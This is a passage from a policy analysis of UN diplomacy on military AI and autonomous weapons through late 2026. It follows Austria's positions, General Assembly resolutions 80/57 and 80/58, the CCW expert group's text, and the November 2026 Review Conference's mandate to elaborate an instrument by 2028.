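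Austria has not explained why it left the phrase out of its reply on military AI. Norway used the phrase for military AI in general, drawing particular attention to decision-support systems, so its use was not limited to the debate on weapons. Austria may have wanted to avoid a disputed term while discussing military AI alongside governments it was working with that resisted a weapons treaty. This is an inference, and a wish to be brief would explain the omission just as well.

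### Whether to keep the two subjects apart

States disagreed about whether to discuss autonomous weapons and military AI together. Several told UNODA that any discussion of military AI should include autonomous weapons, while others saw the two discussions as complementary. Austria treated the two subjects separately in its reply, but the only reason it gave was that the UN had been discussing autonomous weapons for years.

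Austria uses several forums, and Alexander Kmentt, its ambassador to the UN in Geneva, has since argued that one is not enough, particularly if states also consider military AI in general (Kmentt 2026, *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*). He noted that many countries have not joined the CCW, and that the experts there concentrate on humanitarian law and leave out matters such as proliferation and human rights. These are good reasons to discuss autonomous weapons in New York as well as Geneva, but they do not show that states should discuss military AI separately.

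A better argument for separation is that it protects the treaty talks. This is an inference, since Austria has not given it as a motive, but the other replies suggest how a merger might have hurt the talks. By the spring of 2025, the experts in Geneva were already working on a draft text about autonomous weapons, whereas the General Assembly had only just taken up military AI. South Korea told UNODA that binding rules on military AI would be premature. Russia considered the Geneva group the best forum for the whole subject. If states had accepted that idea, the group would have had to cover all of military AI under the same consensus rule, with little chance of finishing a text on weapons by 2026.

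In May 2025, Austria also said that the US-led declaration, REAIM and other conferences all contributed to "momentum for the regulation" of autonomous weapons, but it did not explain how. The United States led the declaration while opposing treaty negotiations, so states that support responsible military AI will not necessarily support a treaty.

Several civil society groups were concerned about AI-assisted targeting, which can fall between the two tracks. The Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares gave the example of Lavender and Gospel, two AI targeting tools reportedly used in Gaza, in its *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. A person has to approve the targets, but little is publicly known about how often people reject the software's recommendations or whether they understand how it produces them. If they approve targets as a matter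 of routine, the system raises much the same problem as an autonomous weapon.

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, 2025), whose members include experts in AI, law and philosophy, argued that speed makes this worse. It warned that generating targets faster and in greater numbers can make human judgement impossible or meaningless. For example, an officer assessing 200 proposed targets in an eight-hour shift has less than two and a half minutes for each. That may be enough time to notice an obvious mistake, but not to check who is in a building.

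The objection also comes from outside campaign groups. Mexico, which sponsored both of Austria's resolutions on autonomous weapons, told UNODA that states should not fragment the discussion and should make these weapons an integral part of it. The ICRC also wanted the broader discussion to include rules on autonomous weapons, to avoid gaps in the law, although it would accept a treaty from any forum.

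In *WILPF Submission to the UN Secretary-General's Report on Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, Acheson (2025) went much further and opposed all military use of AI. Acheson considered governance insufficient because developers seek profit and power. Ending all military use would avoid any gap between the tracks, but it would also rule out uses that may save lives, such as the mine-clearing drones that France described in its reply.

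Austria has partly addressed the problem of routine approval. At the May 2025 consultations, it warned against "rubber-stamping" and said that nobody should be able to evade the rules on autonomous weapons through "nominal human input". It also favoured a broad interpretation of what counts as an autonomous weapon, and asked to what extent the components of one have to be in the same place. Under a broad enough interpretation, a treaty could treat targeting software in a headquarters and a drone hundreds of kilometres away as one weapon if the person between them approves targets without really considering them.

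Such a treaty would not cover every danger, because an officer may review a recommendation carefully and still be misled by the data behind it. ICRAC pointed out that developers train targeting software on vague categories such as "affiliates" of an armed group, so the software may label civilians as fighters before anyone sees the result. Because a person makes the final decision, this problem falls under the military AI track.

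The objection is more convincing as a criticism of how little Austria asked of the First Committee's debate on military AI than as a case for merging that debate with the treaty talks. AutoNorms accepted the division and told UNODA that the First Committee should focus on decision-support systems in its debate. Austria could have made the same request without endangering the treaty talks, and proposed applying its 2024 conditions to software that recommends targets.

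## What the UN did next on military AI and on autonomous weapons

### The Secretary-General's conclusions

António Guterres ended report A/80/78 with twelve paragraphs of his own. In them, he accepts that AI can make military operations more accurate and reduce human error, but sees a serious challenge in keeping people responsible and accountable. He treats the General Assembly's affirmation that international law applies to military AI as a baseline, and says important questions remain about how that law applies.

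In paragraph 58, on the use of force, Guterres writes that reported uses of AI in current conflicts raise concerns about human control and about AI's role in fighting in densely populated areas. He calls machines with "the power and discretion to take human lives" politically unacceptable and morally repugnant.

This describes autonomous weapons, although Guterres does not use the term in his conclusions. He also does not repeat the call for a treaty by 2026 from his 2024 report on these weapons. It is less clear whether he had decision-support systems in mind too, since they formally leave the decision to a person.

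The Secretary-General urges nuclear-armed states to agree that humans, not machines, will make any decision to use nuclear weapons. He also encourages states to develop transparency and confidence-building measures within their regions. Like Austria, he warns that AI could make biological weapons easier to acquire, but several other states had told him the same.

In paragraph 66, Guterres recommends that states take "concrete steps" at the Assembly's eightieth session, which opened in September 2025, towards "a dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI. States had disagreed in their replies about whether to have a new UN process, and one view was that it would be inappropriate at this time. Guterres went further than Austria, which had not asked for such a process.

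### Resolution 80/58 and the talks on military AI

On 6 November 2025 the General Assembly's First Committee approved a second resolution on military AI, draft L.46, by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/58, by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). Austria neither opposed the resolution nor abstained.

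The United States had sponsored the 2024 draft on the same subject and voted for it. It now argued that the new text risked leading to a global governance regime with centralised control over a critical technology. Klare linked this change to President Trump's aim of winning a race for global dominance in AI.

The United States was objecting to what the resolution might lead to, since the text itself created no such regime. The Assembly decided in the resolution to hold a three-day meeting in Geneva in 2026, where states could discuss the Secretary-General's conclusions, proposals for norms and possible next steps. Civil society, academia and industry could also take part. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs was to give the First Committee a factual summary in the autumn. The Assembly scheduled no further meetings.

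On the same day, the full Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in the systems that command and control nuclear weapons, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. In it, the Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of these systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. Guterres had made a similar request to the nuclear-armed states in A/80/78. Four of them, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, voted against the resolution.

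The Geneva meeting, held from 15 to 17 June 2026, was the first on military AI under UN auspices, according to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). The United States did not attend. The agenda in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) began with an overview of A/80/78, but this does not show that anyone discussed Austria's contribution to the report. Klare mentions the Russian and South Korean representatives but no Austrian statement.

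Participants spent much of the meeting on software that recommends courses of action to commanders, and on targeting systems such as Maven, which American forces used to help identify targets in Iran earlier in 2026. Austria's submission had covered such systems in a single sentence. Many participants warned that faster decisions leave less time for informed human judgement and could cause escalation and unnecessary civilian deaths.

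Participants disagreed on a remedy. Proposals ranged from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure. Participants largely agreed that more consultations would be useful, and South Korea's ambassador suggested that states use the following months to prepare options for the General Assembly.

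In October the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) announced a separate forum on military AI for governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The forum is part of a centre on AI, peace and security that the institute set up that summer with money from all five major nuclear powers, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). The institute is also writing voluntary guidelines for companies and studying how armed groups misuse AI. Its director, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do.

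Russia and the United States helped to pay for the centre after voting against the Assembly's three-day meeting. One possible reason is that a research institute can bring people together and suggest guidelines but cannot open treaty negotiations. The forum is also not the process that Guterres recommended, because states would have to establish that process themselves.

The Assembly has carried out paragraph 66 only in a limited sense. At its eightieth session it arranged the Geneva meeting but did not establish a lasting process. Vestner and Cleobury, in *AI in the Military Domain* (July 2026), still described a permanent forum as a possibility. They thought it could bring scattered discussions together, but expected the patchwork of existing initiatives and the great powers' reluctance to make this difficult.

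### Austria's 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons

On 24 October 2025, Austria introduced draft L.41 on autonomous weapons in the First Committee on behalf of itself and 21 other states. The Austrian diplomat Caroline Wörgötter stressed that progress in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in Geneva was urgent. Austria presented the draft as encouragement for that group (Austria, 2025).

The UN draft mainly called on the parties to the CCW to work towards completing the expert group's set of elements for an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations". It did not call for a treaty. It also encouraged more exchanges among states and wider membership of the convention, and placed autonomous weapons on the Assembly's agenda for 2026. The sponsors noted Guterres's calls for negotiations on a binding instrument only in the preamble, where they also took note of resolution 79/239 and said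 that the discussions on military AI and autonomous weapons should complement each other.

Austria was therefore pressing for negotiations in Geneva and keeping the subject before the General Assembly. Unlike the 2024 resolution, the new one did not arrange another round of consultations in New York. It also did not specify the legal status of the future instrument, so a state could support it without accepting that negotiations should produce a treaty.

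The full Assembly adopted the draft on 1 December 2025 as resolution 80/57, by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it. China, Iran, Poland and Türkiye were among those that abstained.

Support barely changed from 2024, when 166 states voted in favour, but the number of opponents rose from three to six and abstentions fell from 15 to 7. The most significant new opponent was the United States, which had supported Austria's first resolution in committee in 2023. India, which had abstained in 2024, neither opposed the new resolution nor abstained.

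The United Nations catalogue entry for resolution 80/57 also lists China and Russia as "additional sponsors". This is almost certainly a mistake, because Russia voted against the resolution and China abstained. The entry's source for these names is the record of a different meeting.

### The text agreed in September 2026

The expert group had until the end of 2026 to formulate its elements. In 2024, its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, gave the group a draft known as the "rolling text", which he revised as the talks went on.

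One of the main disputes was whether international humanitarian law already requires human control and judgement over weapons. According to Bruun and colleagues, Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross argued in 2025 that it does so implicitly, while the United States considered human control and judgement useful ways to comply with the law but not legal requirements. On Austria's view, a treaty would spell out a duty that all states already have, even those that never join it, whereas on the American view it could create a new duty only for the states that accept it.

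Austria spoke more often than any state except Russia at the group's March 2026 session, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By 4 September, the same monitoring group had counted 76 states that supported using the text as a basis for negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. But these states had endorsed versions from before the last week of talks, when the text changed considerably.

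The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The following week, states discussed it at a preparatory meeting for the CCW's Review Conference. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, In den Bosch told delegates that the text described what counts as a lethal autonomous weapons system and required control and human judgement to ensure that people use these weapons lawfully. He said its measures to reduce risks were based on a requirement that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect, and that the text also covered responsibility and accountability.

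Some of this resembles what Austria proposed in 2024, when it also wanted users to understand a weapon before deploying it. France told the meeting that the report confirmed the two-tier approach. However, delegates disagreed about how far the text covered human control in practice. Italy thought it contained concrete measures, whereas Panama said that ethical considerations and practical guidance on control had been lost. France wanted more work on legal reviews of modified weapons, on testing, and on limits to a system's ability to change its own mission parameters.

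Austria said the outcome was "quite below our expectations". It complained that the group had deleted important paragraphs and that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental. But it called the common ground on core elements a considerable achievement and a solid basis for the next step.

The text created no legal duties. The group recommended that the Review Conference endorse it, "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and decide by consensus how the work should continue. At the preparatory meeting, states expressed very different views on how to continue.

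| State | What it wanted from the Review Conference |
|---|---|
| Austria | A mandate to negotiate a protocol; opposed another mandate merely for discussion |
| Panama | Negotiations on a protocol with prohibitions and regulations; without them, at most five days of meetings |
| Switzerland | Negotiations on a binding instrument, possibly combined with political commitments |
| France | Could support a mandate to negotiate, but would look for wording that everyone accepted |
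| China | A mandate that all parties could accept, and further development of rules under the CCW |
| India | More time for discussion, and exchanges on how states apply the agreed elements |
| United States | Several years of expert work, with more sessions and specialised subgroups |
| Russia | A new mandate for discussion; saw no convincing case for new restrictions |

Before the conference, in October 2026, 163 states also supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in the First Committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The figure is for the committee, not the full Assembly. Austria may well have been behind this resolution too, since it had sponsored all three earlier ones with a varied group of states, but the vote total does not establish who tabled it.

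### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Review Conference met in Geneva in the week of 16 November. Beforehand, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that it open negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. They wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a second-hand summary of a Guardian report.

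At the conference's midpoint, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a treaty, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Automated Decision Research had counted 130 in September, but it includes every state that has expressed support since its monitoring began, even some outside the CCW.

The proposal failed because the CCW requires consensus. After a night of negotiations, the conference ended early on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible instrument by 2028, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The mandate gives the parties two years for this work and leaves the legal status of the result open. In 2027 they are due to meet in March and again in August and September.

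The new mandate goes a little further than the 2023 one, in which the parties asked experts to formulate elements of an instrument. They have now agreed to work on the instrument itself. But they could still end up with a political declaration, and any of them can block the text. Russia said in September that it saw no case for new prohibitions or restrictions, so a binding protocol would require a major change in its position.

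Governments and campaigners judged the result very differently. Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the proceedings, called it a significant step forward in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but admitted that the glass could be seen as half full or half empty. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The conference did not produce the binding agreement that Guterres had hoped for by the end of 2026.

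Russia and the United States both resisted a commitment to binding rules. Bot Mutiny reported that diplomats quoted in the Guardian said Russia had deliberately stalled the talks, while the American delegates had looked for a text that everyone could accept. The United States had proposed a five-year timetable. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch rejected it and said that states could negotiate a treaty within 15 months.

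The Guardian's list of states that preferred a non-binding agreement also included France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. In September 2025, France and Germany had joined Austria and 39 other CCW parties in saying that they were ready to move towards negotiations, but the 42 states had not said whether the instrument should be binding. The number of states ready to negotiate therefore overstates support for the binding treaty that Austria wants.

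Austria had warned in September that "another deliberative mandate" would not settle the remaining disputes. The conference went beyond deliberation by requiring the parties to work on an instrument, but it did not adopt the clear mandate to negotiate a protocol that Austria had requested.

States that want a treaty could negotiate it elsewhere, either in the General Assembly or outside the UN, as governments did for the conventions on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Bruun and colleagues had expected this to depend on whether the CCW's parties could agree on a way forward by the end of 2026. The new mandate weakens the case for leaving the CCW, because the parties did agree on something. South Africa, which wants a mandate to negotiate, warned in September against moving the talks out of the CCW.

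Keeping the talks in the CCW also has a drawback, because states that have not joined the convention have less say. Austrian ambassador Kmentt told a meeting of the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security dialogue in the Asia-Pacific, that CCW membership was particularly limited in that region. On the last day of the Review Conference, the exclusion of several non-members from the negotiations led to a rare protest in the chamber, and Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair.
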